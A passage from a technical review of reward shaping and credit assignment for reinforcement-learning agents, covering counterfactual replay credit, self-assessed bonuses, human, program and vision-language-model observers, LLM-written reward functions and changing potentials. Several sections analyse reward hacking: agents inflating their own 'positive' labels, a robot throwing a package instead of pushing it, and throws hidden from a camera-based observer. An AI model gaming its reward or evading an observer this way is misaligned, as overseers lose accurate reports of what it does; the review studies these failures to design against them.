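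A later, rewritten version of the paper, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has narrower aims. It calls the method PCCC-RL and concentrates on question answering, and its main results no longer include the hacking rates. The experiments in this version are therefore better evidence for the current method than those rates, and the procedure is also described more exactly there.

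In these experiments, the agent can search for passages, read one, verify a claim against the text, or give a final answer. For example, one question asks for the birthplace of the founder of Cedar Museum. One passage names the founder, Mara Lin, and another gives her birthplace. The agent scores 1 only if it answers correctly and cites all the supporting passages. To measure a search's value, the program restores the tools to their state just before the search and continues twice, once with that search and once with another permitted action. The same frozen agent finishes both branches. The difference between the two final scores, D, is one noisy measurement of the search's value.

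Replaying every decision would be too expensive, so a predictor estimates the credit of each action in advance and the program replays only a random selection. If d is the predicted credit, q is the probability of a replay, and S is 1 when the replay takes place and 0 otherwise, the action receives

credit = d + (S / q)(D − d).

Suppose the predictor gives 0.2, the program replays one such decision in four, and the action is really worth 0.5, with D being 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Three times out of four there is no replay, and the credit is 0.2. With a replay, the credit is either 0.2 + 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.4 or 0.2 + 4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6. Over many cases the credit averages 0.5, the action's real worth, even though the predictor was wrong. However, the correction is occasionally very large, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it can then dominate a batch.

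The program also has to choose the alternative independently of the action it will be compared with. Suppose one search leads to success 60% of the time and another 30%. If the program compared the first with an alternative that succeeds 70% of the time and the second with one that succeeds 10% of the time, their credits would be −0.1 and +0.2, and training would favour the worse search. If the alternatives for both searches come from the same distribution, the better search receives the higher credit on average.

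A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PCCC-RL gave correct and fully supported answers to 56.71% of the questions in HotpotQA and 36.82% in MuSiQue, two question sets that require linking several facts. The most informative baseline replayed the same volume of decisions on the same schedule, but fitted a process score to the results and used it directly. PCCC-RL beat this baseline by 4.19 and 3.86 points, averaged over eight training runs. GRPO reached 49.30% and 29.50%. Removing the credit for verification lowered the MuSiQue result by 1.10 points, so the verification steps helped somewhat in this setting.

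In a stricter comparison, where both methods started from the same model and made one update from the same replay records, PCCC-RL led by only 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Its advantage appeared only over many updates and depended on the compute budget. At the largest budget that all the methods shared on MuSiQue, choosing decisions for replay uniformly worked better than PCCC-RL's selection, as did an earlier branching method. For the same number of real attempts, PCCC-RL needed about twice as much compute as training on the final reward alone.

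This kind of credit compares a step with its alternatives, so a step gets zero if the alternatives would have worked just as well, even if the agent needed one of them. The credit also depends on the frozen agent that finishes the task. Because it measures the effect on the final score, a step that fools a faulty checker gets full credit. With 20% of the verifier's labels corrupted, the MuSiQue result fell from 36.82% to 30.21%. Meng and colleagues expect wrong labels to be the main cause of failure in practice. They also note that replay requires an environment that a program can restore exactly, which rules out live services and irreversible actions unless someone builds a reproducible copy.

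*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the same principle outside language agents and contrasts skill with luck. The last action in a lucky trajectory has no causal effect on the return, so it should receive no credit, but only the causal method, among those tested, distinguished luck from skill. Its credit assignment is equivalent to redistributing the reward in a way that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A method can therefore credit individual steps and still keep policy invariance, which pattern bonuses lose.

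Researchers could test RLVMR's tags in the same way, by returning to the moment before a tagged reflection, letting the agent continue with and without the reflection, and comparing how often each branch succeeds. Zijing Zhang and colleagues observed fewer redundant actions, which suggests that the training changed behaviour but does not identify which tags were responsible.

### Scores the agent gives itself

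Some methods have the agent assess its own performance. In *RetroAgent* (Xiaoying Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent looks back on each attempt and produces three things: a score φ between 0 and 1 for the share of subtasks it completed, a prediction of whether the attempt succeeded, and a written lesson for later attempts. If an agent in the online shop finds the right product but fails to buy it, it gets the same task reward as an agent that found nothing, though its φ can be higher.

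The bonus pays for φ only where it exceeds a baseline Φ:

bonus = max(φ − Φ, 0).

Φ is the best success rate in any earlier group of attempts at the same task, and it starts at 0. On the first visit to a task, a failed attempt with φ = 0.6 earns 0.6. If two of the eight attempts in that group succeed, Φ rises to 0.25, and a similar failure on the next visit earns 0.35. Once six of eight have succeeded, Φ is 0.75 and the same failure earns nothing. Φ never falls, so after one group in which all eight attempts succeed, the bonus for that task stays at zero. Unlike a novelty bonus, which rewards unfamiliar situations, this one is meant to reward only progress beyond what the agent can already do.

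But φ is an estimated share of subtasks completed, whereas Φ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that solves a task three times out of four can earn a bonus for a failed attempt in which it completed four out of five subtasks, since 0.8 exceeds 0.75.

Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues support the bonus with a proposition. An attempt counts as valuable if φ exceeds Φ by at least δ, and p is the probability that a policy produces such an attempt. The expected shaped reward is then at least the expected task reward plus δp. This inequality is correct, but it does not support their conclusion that, among policies with equal task reward, the shaped reward favours those with a higher p. If δ = 0.1, a policy whose φ exceeds Φ by exactly 0.1 in half its attempts earns an average bonus of 0.05. One with the same task reward whose φ exceeds Φ by 0.5 in a fifth of its attempts earns 0.10,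 so its shaped reward is higher despite its lower p. The conclusion also doesn't cover policies whose task rewards differ, and the inequality holds even when the scores are wrong, because valuable attempts are identified using the agent's own φ.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, RetroAgent beat GRPO by 18.3% on ALFWorld, 15.4% on WebShop, 27.1% on the box-pushing game Sokoban and 8.9% on MineSweeper. These figures do not measure the bonus alone, because the full system also stores the written lessons and supplies the most useful ones in later attempts.

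Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, ask for a judgement during the attempt. In their method, Self-Guide, the model writes a short reason and a label before each action. The label is "positive" if the attempt is making progress, "negative" for a wasted or harmful step and "neutral" otherwise. The model then chooses its action with this assessment in view. During training the program also turns the labels into rewards of +0.1, −0.1 and 0, and adds them to the task reward:

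R = R_task + λ × (sum of the label rewards).

Over 100 training steps, the weight λ stays at 0 until step 40, rises to 1 by step 50, remains there until step 70 and returns to 0 by step 80. Wang and colleagues keep it at 0 early on because the model's judgements are still too poor to serve as a target. They remove the bonus later because it is not potential-based, and keeping it would pull the final policy away from the task.

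Because Self-Guide uses the assessment in two ways, the experiments can separate the benefit of writing it from the benefit of paying for it:

| Benchmark and model size | GRPO | With written assessments | With assessments and label rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7 billion | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
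| ScienceWorld, 1.7 billion | 42.6% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| ScienceWorld, 7 billion | 64.0% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| WebShop, 4 billion | 71.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 65.6% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

Averaged over the nine rows, having the model write assessments before it acts added 8.2 points, and rewarding the labels added another 4.1. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward. The label rewards helped in every row, though by less than one point in one of them. Results differ between laboratories by similar amounts. GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 83.6% on ALFWorld here and 75.0% in the SELAUR experiments, a wider gap than the label rewards produced in any row.

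The timing of the bonus mattered more than its presence. Wang and colleagues compared schedules in a test whose figures match those of the smallest model on WebShop. Rewarding labels from the start gave 39.7%, well below the 49.2% for assessments without a bonus. Rewarding them from step 40 onwards gave 53.2%, and the full schedule, which later withdraws the bonus, gave 56.3%.

The judgements also helped less on tasks that were less familiar to the agent. Before any training, writing assessments raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 20.3% to 58.6% on ALFWorld, but only from 11.3% to 17.6% on WebShop and from 9.9% to 10.4% on ScienceWorld. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the guidance depends on familiarity with the task. This is a problem for a self-scored reward, because designers most need a bonus on tasks the agent cannot yet do.

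### The incentive to inflate

In Self-Guide, the reward trains the labels along with the actions. Of two attempts with the same actions, the one with more "positive" labels scores higher, and GRPO makes those labels more likely. Nothing in the formula rewards accurate labels. The labels can also outweigh the task reward. With λ = 1 and a task reward of 1, a failed ALFWorld attempt that lasts the maximum 50 steps and labels every step positive scores 5, while a ten-step success with all positive labels scores 2. In ScienceWorld and WebShop, where attempts last up to 30 and 15 steps, the labels can contribute as much as 3 and 1.5.

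Some features of the training limit this distortion. The bonus is active for only 40 of the 100 training steps, and in the last 20 the agent trains on the task reward alone. The agent also acts on its own assessments, so a false "positive" can lead it to continue with a bad approach and fail. When Wang and colleagues fixed the acting model and varied only the version that wrote the assessments, later versions helped it more, so the assessments cannot have become meaningless boilerplate. They could still have become too favourable, since an assessment can give a useful reason alongside an overly positive label.

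The main experiments measure success rates and task scores, but not how often a "positive" label was deserved. A rising share of positive labels in failed attempts would be a direct sign of inflation. Without that figure, it is unclear why giving the reward from the start worked poorly. The early labels may have been unreliable, as Wang and colleagues believe, or the model may have learned to write "positive" before it learned to judge.

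A fixed judge would remove the incentive to change the labels, but their attempt at one failed. They trained a small model to imitate a much larger one's assessments, and using it to train the agent made learning unstable. They say this happened because the small model had learned from a fixed set of attempts, while the agent's behaviour kept changing.

In RetroAgent, the agent gives its score φ after the attempt, and the bonus trains the choices made during the attempt, so no term directly rewards the agent for writing a higher φ. However, the agent can still learn to produce attempts that look like progress when it scores them. In one version of the method, the model that reflects also receives the true outcome and an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome, which makes it harder for the model to mistake a failure for a success.

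In the other version, training rewards the reflection when it correctly predicts success or failure. This reward checks the prediction but not φ, the number that sets the bonus. Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues also multiply this reward by the task reward. If a failed attempt earns 0, a correct prediction of failure also earns 0, so a model that always predicts success earns as much from its predictions as one that is always right. A fixed reward for each correct prediction, whatever the outcome, would fix this. Checking φ would require something more, such as a program that counts completed subtasks.

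## Rewards built from outside observations

An agent that scores its own progress can raise its reward by raising its scores. Designers can prevent this by basing the reward on outside observations, such as a person's judgement of what the agent does, a program's check of each move, a simulator's records, or a model's assessment of video of the agent. The agent then has to change its behaviour to change its reward. But each of these methods covers only part of that behaviour and can assess that part wrongly.

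### People who mark unwanted behaviour

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) designed ITERS for tasks where the designer has got the reward wrong, and describe it in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. They argue that people find it hard to write down a good reward for driving but easy to recognise a car that is going too fast. They say earlier methods used human feedback to speed up learning and assumed that it agreed with the task reward, whereas they built ITERS for feedback that contradicts that reward.

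One of their test tasks shows why a designer might want shaping to change which policy is best. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent receives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning on the spot. Without discounting, walking to a goal four cells ahead gives a return of −4 + 1 = −3, while turning until time runs out gives 0, so the agent learns to stay where it is. Potential-based shaping wouldn't fix this, because it would preserve that policy.

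ITERS trains the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, depending on the task, and then shows a person the ten attempts that scored highest under the current reward. The person marks where any unwanted stretch starts and ends. They can also explain the objection by pointing to a feature of the state, pointing to an action, or writing a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". From each marked stretch the program generates 10,000 variants, keeping whatever the explanation mentions and randomising the rest. A neural network, R_s, learns from these to predict how many times the person has marked a given stretch. In the next round of training, the agent receives at each step

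r = R + λR_s(the most recent states and actions),

where λ sets the strength of the feedback. R_s predicts a number of complaints, so it needs a minus sign to act as the penalty that Gajcin and colleagues describe, although their formula adds it. If the person keeps marking the same behaviour, the predicted number rises and the penalty grows. Suppose that turning round and round comes to cost 0.1 per step. An agent that spins for 50 steps then gets −5, which is worse than walking to the goal.

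| Task | Missing from the task reward | Marked behaviour | Best λ | Marked stretches, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Motorway driving | Penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
| Ordering stock | Cost of deliveries | More than five orders in seven days | 0.5 | 4.3 |

With these settings, the agents in the grid and the stock task performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward from the start. On the motorway, the agent reduced its lane changes to the number made by an agent trained on the correct reward. In the grid, a λ of 0.05 was too weak to correct the agent within 50 rounds, but 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues believe that the stronger penalty also discouraged good actions.

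A program, not a person, gave the feedback in these experiments. It marked the stretches that met the condition in the table and supplied the matching explanation each time. The results show that ITERS can turn consistent complaints into a working penalty, but they don't show that people can be that consistent. Making the 123 marks in the motorway experiment would also be a fair amount of work for someone watching recordings.

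The explanations save labour, but they can mislead the network. On the motorway, the simulated user points to the car's sideways position, so the program randomises everything else, including where the other cars are. The network then learns to penalise frequent lane changes in any traffic, even where they would avoid a crash. The person also sees only the ten best-scoring attempts, so a fault that appears in mediocre attempts goes unmarked until attempts with that fault score high enough to be shown.

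### Programs that check each move

If the rules of a task are exact enough, a program can judge every move without a human. In Verifiable Process Rewards, the method of Yuan and colleagues, a checker gives each move 1 or 0. In tic-tac-toe, the checker searches ahead with 10,000 simulations per move and gives 1 to the move with the highest estimated value. The Sudoku puzzles have 40 blanks and a single solution, and the checker gives 1 for a digit that matches it. For Minesweeper, on a 5 × 5 board with five mines, the checker considers every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. It gives 1 for opening a cell with the lowest probability of holding a mine, or for flagging a cell that must hold one.

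These rewards replace the task reward, so in Bahrpeyma's terms this is reward replacement, not shaping. Yuan and colleagues also set γ to 0, so each move is trained only on its own immediate reward. A move's later effects therefore influence training only if the checker accounts for them. The Sudoku checker does, since a correct digit stays correct until the end of the puzzle. When the Minesweeper checker has to guess, it evaluates only the next move. The safest cell may reveal little, while a slightly riskier one might reveal enough to solve the rest of the board, so an agent that follows this checker perfectly may still lose games that a better player would win.

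To explain why checking each move should help, Yuan and colleagues use a simplified model. An attempt has T moves, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and it succeeds only if every move is right. The strength of the expected push towards a higher p is

- Tp(1 − p) if the agent receives a reward for each correct move,
- Tpᵀ(1 − p) if it receives a reward only for success.

With p = 0.9 and T = 40 (the number of blanks in the Sudoku puzzles), rewarding each move gives a push of 3.6, while rewarding success gives about 0.06. The gap widens with longer attempts because pᵀ shrinks exponentially. The model exaggerates the benefit of rewarding each move when an agent can recover from a mistake, and Yuan and colleagues expect only a constant-factor improvement where partial success counts.

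They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, for 100 updates on each game. The tic-tac-toe figures are average results against a strong opponent. The best an agent can expect is 0, which it gets by drawing every game.

| Reward | Tic-tac-toe, moving first | Tic-tac-toe, moving second | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.31 | −0.35 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
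| Final outcome | −0.18 | −0.21 | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Estimates from the model's own play | −0.11 | −0.20 | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| Checker | −0.09 | −0.11 | 56.3% | 10.4% |

For the third row, the model estimated the value of each position by playing on from it 100 times without its usual written reasoning. The reward for a move was the change in that estimate. This method also gave the agent a reward at every step, but in Sudoku and Minesweeper it did worse than rewarding the outcome alone, so frequent rewards are evidently not enough if they are noisy.

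The trained models also did slightly better on tasks they had not practised. After training on Minesweeper with the checker, the model completed 28.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 24.2% before training and 26.2% after training on Minesweeper outcomes. Those differences are not much larger than the variation between evaluation runs, which was more than two points. In the online shop, no version completed more than 2.2% of the tasks.

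#### How wrong a checker can be

Yuan and colleagues also bound how much an imperfect checker can distort training. Training adjusts the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Each move the model makes contributes to the gradient its reward multiplied by a vector of length at most G. A wrong verdict changes the reward by 1, so if the checker is wrong on a fraction ε of moves, the average gradient is off by at most Gε.

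Halving the error rate therefore halves the bound. The paper's main text also says that longer attempts do not amplify errors, but a remark in an appendix limits this claim to an average over moves from a fixed set of positions. If training instead sums over the moves in an attempt, the bound can grow with the attempt's length.

The bound covers only the size of the error, but its pattern also matters. Suppose a checker reverses its verdict at random on 20% of moves. Good moves then earn 0.8 on average and bad moves 0.2, so the agent still learns to prefer good moves, only more slowly. Now suppose the error rate is the same, but the wrong verdicts all fall on one kind of position, which makes up 20% of play. In those positions every good move earns 0 and every bad move earns 1, so the agent learns to play them badly.

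In tic-tac-toe, Yuan and colleagues weakened the checker by letting it search less. With 1,000 simulations per move instead of 10,000, the agent's results slipped only to −0.13 moving first and −0.15 moving second. With 100 simulations, they fell to −0.48 and −0.52, well below those of the untrained model, and the agent's average on seven general reasoning benchmarks fell from 60.9 to 58.5. Rewarding the outcome, which needs no judgement of individual moves, would have been the better choice here. The experiment varies the amount of search, not the checker's error rate, so it doesn't establish how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate.

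Even a perfect checker of moves has a limited view. A correct digit in Sudoku earns 1 whether the agent deduced it or guessed.

### Reward functions written by language models

When a task has no exact checker, a simulator may still record positions, speeds and contacts, and a programmer can write code that calculates a reward from them. Language models can now write this code, an approach made well known by Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023). *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka as a greedy search. A language model writes a batch of reward functions, the system trains an agent with each, and the best function becomes the starting point for the next batch. The model receives feedback as numbers, such as the success rate and the size of each component of the reward.

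A greedy search discards reward functions that perform badly now but could become excellent after one or two changes. Gao and colleagues therefore store every function and its results in a tree and use a search algorithm to decide which one to develop next. They report better results than earlier methods on 17 control tasks. Like Eureka, their system still ranks functions by an evaluation score such as the success rate, so a fault the score doesn't measure won't lower a function's rank.

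*When LLM Reward Design Fails* looks at what goes wrong in the code. Its experiments use Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two types of failure kept recurring:

- Reward flooding: small rewards at every step add up and drown out the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey paid 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles and completed about 5% of its attempts.
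- Misunderstanding the environment: the code uses the wrong number for an action, or reads a field that does not exist.

More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

The proposed remedy is to train an agent for 500 attempts with the function, then revise the function based on the results. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the measurements and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, the final function is fixed and a new agent trains with it for 3,000 attempts.

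| Task | No shaping | Model's first version | Repaired version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

These are average success rates over ten training runs. Repair made the largest difference on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the task breaks down into steps such as picking up a key. On FourRooms and LavaGap, the agents did best with no added reward, although the human-written reward did nearly as well on LavaGap.

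Results depend heavily on which reward function the model writes. On the larger DoorKey grid, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across agents trained with the same function, but 47.5 points across different functions. If an agent fails with one generated function, the designer has therefore learned little about whether another could work.

The table doesn't show that the warnings produced the gains, because the prompt for repaired versions also listed common failures to avoid, and the prompt for first versions did not. Repair using only the measurements reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The difference between these results and those of the full method, which also includes the specific warnings, was too small to distinguish from chance.

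In a stricter experiment, the model received the list and a complete description of the environment before it wrote its first version. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* repeated this with three language models on two tasks. Repair changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5 improved from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor, while Haiku fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. The complete description also eliminated the wrong action numbers and non-existent fields. So much of the apparent benefit of diagnosis came from better instructions, which required no extra training.

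The warnings can also do harm. In a test with three runs, KeyCorridor success rose from 71% to 100% after the researchers switched off the warning about bonuses. The fault is easier to trace in simulated running, where a robot earns more the faster it goes. This task has no finish line, so the system recorded a success rate of 0 alongside an average reward of around 2,000. An agent exploiting its reward function can produce the same pair of numbers, so the system raised the alarm after every test, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the warning rule with one that checks whether the return is rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement.

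### Models that watch the agent

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to examine the agent's behaviour and find policies that succeed in the wrong way. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With a reward function from Eureka, the robot learned to throw the package instead, which the benchmark counts as a success if the package reaches the target.

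The RDA system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions, each with a component for every subtask. It trains an agent with each function and records some of the agent's attempts. GPT-5 then examines the recordings, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives a reason for each score. The function with the highest average score goes forward, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code to correct the faults it found. The full process takes five rounds. The agent's rewards come from the code rather than directly from GPT-5, and the code is fast enough to run in thousands of simulations at once.

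In one round, the robot pushed the package by leaning on it with its upper body. GPT-5 gave 0.5 to the subtask of placing both hands on the package and changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the robot now gets no reward for moving the package.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for the humanoid. For the alignment score, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated each recording from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction, and the researchers rescaled the average to a 0–1 scale.

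| Tasks | Method | Alignment score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 90% |
| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 87% |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 42% |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | 52% |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's but succeeded less often, so a designer who looked only at success rates would have picked Eureka. The two measures can diverge widely even within one task. In the package task, RDA's early agents delivered the package every time but had an alignment score of 0.30, which later rounds raised to 0.68.

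Analysing the recordings accounts for most of that improvement. Lee and colleagues built up from Eureka to RDA one component at a time on the package task and one tabletop task. Adding the analysis of recordings raised the alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. Then adding the subtasks raised success to 100% but alignment only to 0.84.

The alignment scores would be more convincing if people had given them. One OpenAI model judged behaviour that another had shaped, and the two may miss the same faults. GPT-5, the observer inside RDA, is also less independent than it seems, because it receives the reward values alongside the images and its prompt tells it to use them when deciding whether a subtask succeeded. If the code wrongly registers firm contact, GPT-5 receives that error as evidence that the contact was firm. Lee and colleagues mention the model's limited ability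 to perceive fine visual detail and the resources needed to train an agent for every candidate. Success on the two tasks fell from 100% to 20% when each round used one candidate instead of eight.

#### From preferences to a potential

Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko use a vision-language model's preferences to learn a potential function in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A standard way to turn preferences into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring state x to state y depends on the difference between their scores:

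P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(Φ(y) − Φ(x))).

If the model chooses a picture of the agent holding the key over one of the agent without it in 75% of comparisons, the scores differ by about 1.1. At 90%, they differ by about 2.2. When the scores are used as a potential, the agent gains roughly the difference in scores for picking up the key and loses it for putting the key down.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the designer can add any constant to every score. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, the constant changes how optimistic the agent's first guesses are, but not which policy is best.

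Policy invariance means that the observer's feedback, whether right or wrong, can't change which policy is optimal. Suppose the task reward depends only on whether the package is delivered, not on how. If throwing the package is the best policy for that reward, it remains the best under any potential, even one from a model that correctly classifies throwing as a violation of the instruction. RDA can correct this fault because it changes the objective, but that also means its errors can alter what the agent optimises.

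Lee and colleagues object on more practical grounds to learning rewards from a vision-language model's comparisons, because the comparisons often carry too little information to guide fine movements. The pictures may also omit something that matters. For example, if they do not show whether the agent is carrying the key, the potential cannot reward the agent for picking it up.

### Harder to influence, but with a partial view

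In Self-Guide, an agent could raise its reward on a failed attempt by writing "positive" before every action. An agent can't exploit any of the outside observers that easily. The Sudoku checker rejects a wrong digit no matter what the agent writes about it, and the humanoid has to move its hands to change its contact values.

Training can still favour behaviour that the observer misses. Suppose throwing the package always succeeds and earns 1, while careful pushing succeeds 70% of the time and earns 0.7 on average. An observer deducts 0.5 for every throw it detects. Pushing is better if the observer detects every throw, since throwing then earns 0.5, but throwing is better if it detects only half, since throwing then earns 0.75 on average. If the observer misses throws mainly when the robot's back hides its hands, throws with the back to the camera earn the most, so training makes them more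 common even if the robot has no idea that it is being watched.

The observers differ in what they miss. A reward function uses exact positions, but only those its author thought to include. A model given video can detect an odd way of pushing that nobody anticipated, though it may not be able to tell a firm grip from a light touch. The person in ITERS can object to anything but sees only ten attempts out of thousands. The Sudoku checker is the most dependable of these observers, but it works only because every puzzle has a known solution.

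An outside observer also cannot see everything in the agent's own record. For example, the token probabilities that SELAUR uses reveal uncertainty that the finished move does not show. Giving the observer the agent's written reasoning recovers some of this information, but the agent then writes part of what the observer judges.

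## Reward terms that change as the agent learns

A blind spot in an observer matters less if the designer can correct the reward once the agent starts to exploit it. ITERS does this by retraining its penalty after each round of complaints. Shaping terms also change for other reasons. A bonus that helps an agent early in training can hold it back once it is competent, so Self-Guide withdraws its bonus before training ends. A bonus for exploring should shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. A bonus computed from a model that is still learning changes as the model improves.

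Bahrpeyma calls shaping dynamic only if the rule itself changes after learning has begun. In the grid where an agent collects numbered flags, picking up a flag changes the potential's input, but the formula stays the same throughout training. In RetroAgent, by contrast, the same self-assessed score earns less reward as the baseline rises. The 1999 theorem's guarantee covers a fixed potential function as long as the state includes everything the potential depends on, but a function revised during training needs a further argument.

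### Potentials that change over time

Some researchers used to think that a potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not, provided the bonus has the form

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. Each state's potential is thus fixed at the moment of the visit. Over two moves, the discounted terms add up to

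[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₀, t₀).

The potential of s₁ cancels because both moves use its value from time t₁, even if the designer has revised it in between. In longer trajectories, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way. Under the same conditions on endings as before, only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains, which no action can change.

In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(A) = 0, suppose Φ(B) is 0.5 when the agent enters B. The agent receives a shaping reward of 0.45 for entering. If the designer lowers Φ(B) to 0.2 while the agent is in B, stepping back to A still gives −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting, so the shaping rewards for the round trip sum to zero. On the next visit, entering gives 0.18 and leaving gives −0.18 after discounting.

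Devlin and Kudenko also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values fails when the potential changes during training, because values set beforehand cannot reflect later revisions. Two otherwise identical learners, one given the changing potential and the other given starting values, can therefore explore differently. A designer can use a changing potential to steer exploration throughout training, and a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence still reaches an optimal policy. In GRPO, the bonus still cancels under the conditions given earlier, provided all the attempts in a group start with the same potential.

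The formula is easy to get wrong when the potential comes from advice. Bahrpeyma recounts that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a changing potential by learning a value function from it, and claimed that this preserved the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method could change the optimal policy. Correcting it restored the guarantee but removed much of the benefit.

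### What stored experience does to the guarantee

Many learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past moves that they train on repeatedly because new experience is slow to collect. The theorem describes a bonus given in the order in which the agent visits the states, but a buffer mixes moves from different times.

Suppose the agent enters B when Φ(B) = 0.5, and the program stores a bonus of 0.45 for that move. Later Φ(B) falls to 0.2, so the penalty for leaving B is now 0.2, or 0.18 after discounting. A learner that combines the old record of entering with the new record of leaving calculates a net reward of 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27 for the round trip, so cycling is rewarded again. Repeating it forever would return 0.27 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.42, which is more than the 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.17 from walking out. Either potential would have been harmless if the program had used it for both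 moves.

Bahrpeyma's single-author preprint analyses a related fault within one record. The program updates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old potential for the state it exits. In the corridor, this lets the agent gain reward by repeatedly entering and leaving B when the potential rises. If Φ(B) goes from 0.2 to 0.5, entering B adds the new 0.45, while leaving still subtracts only 0.18.

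Recomputing both potentials in every stored move removes the mismatch. With Φ(B) = 0.2 throughout, the cycle earns 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. Until the potential is next revised, the learner faces an ordinary problem with a fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies. Each revision creates another such problem, and Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem doesn't cover how well a learner copes with a succession of them. Müller and Kudenko recompute stored rewards whenever they retrain the potential they learn from a vision-language model's preferences. Their description doesn't make clear whether they recompute both potentials or only one, so Bahrpeyma reports their claim of policy invariance without endorsing it.

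Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the parts of modern training where guarantees and practice often diverge. A common version divides each reward by a running estimate of how widely rewards vary. If that estimate doubles between entering and leaving B, the penalty for leaving falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The agent gains 0.45 on entering and loses only 0.225 on leaving, after discounting, even though the potential never changed.

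### Bonuses for the unfamiliar

Novelty bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, without any schedule. In a simple version, the agent earns 0.1/√n on its nth visit to a state, which is 0.1 the first time and 0.01 the hundredth. In large environments an agent may never see the same state twice, so designers often use prediction error instead of visit counts. One such bonus rewards the agent when a network fails to predict what happens next. Another, random network distillation, trains a network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error is small for kinds of observation it has often trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones.

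These bonuses can attract an agent to noise. Suppose cell A contains a screen that shows a new random pattern at every step. Each pattern counts as new, and no network can learn to predict the next one. If watching gives a bonus of 0.1 per step indefinitely, its return is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, while the return for walking out is 0.9 once the novelty of the cells has worn off, so the best policy for this reward is to watch the screen. The second kind of prediction bonus is less vulnerable because its network predicts a fixed function of the present observation instead of the next observation. It can still reward patterns unlike any the network has trained on.

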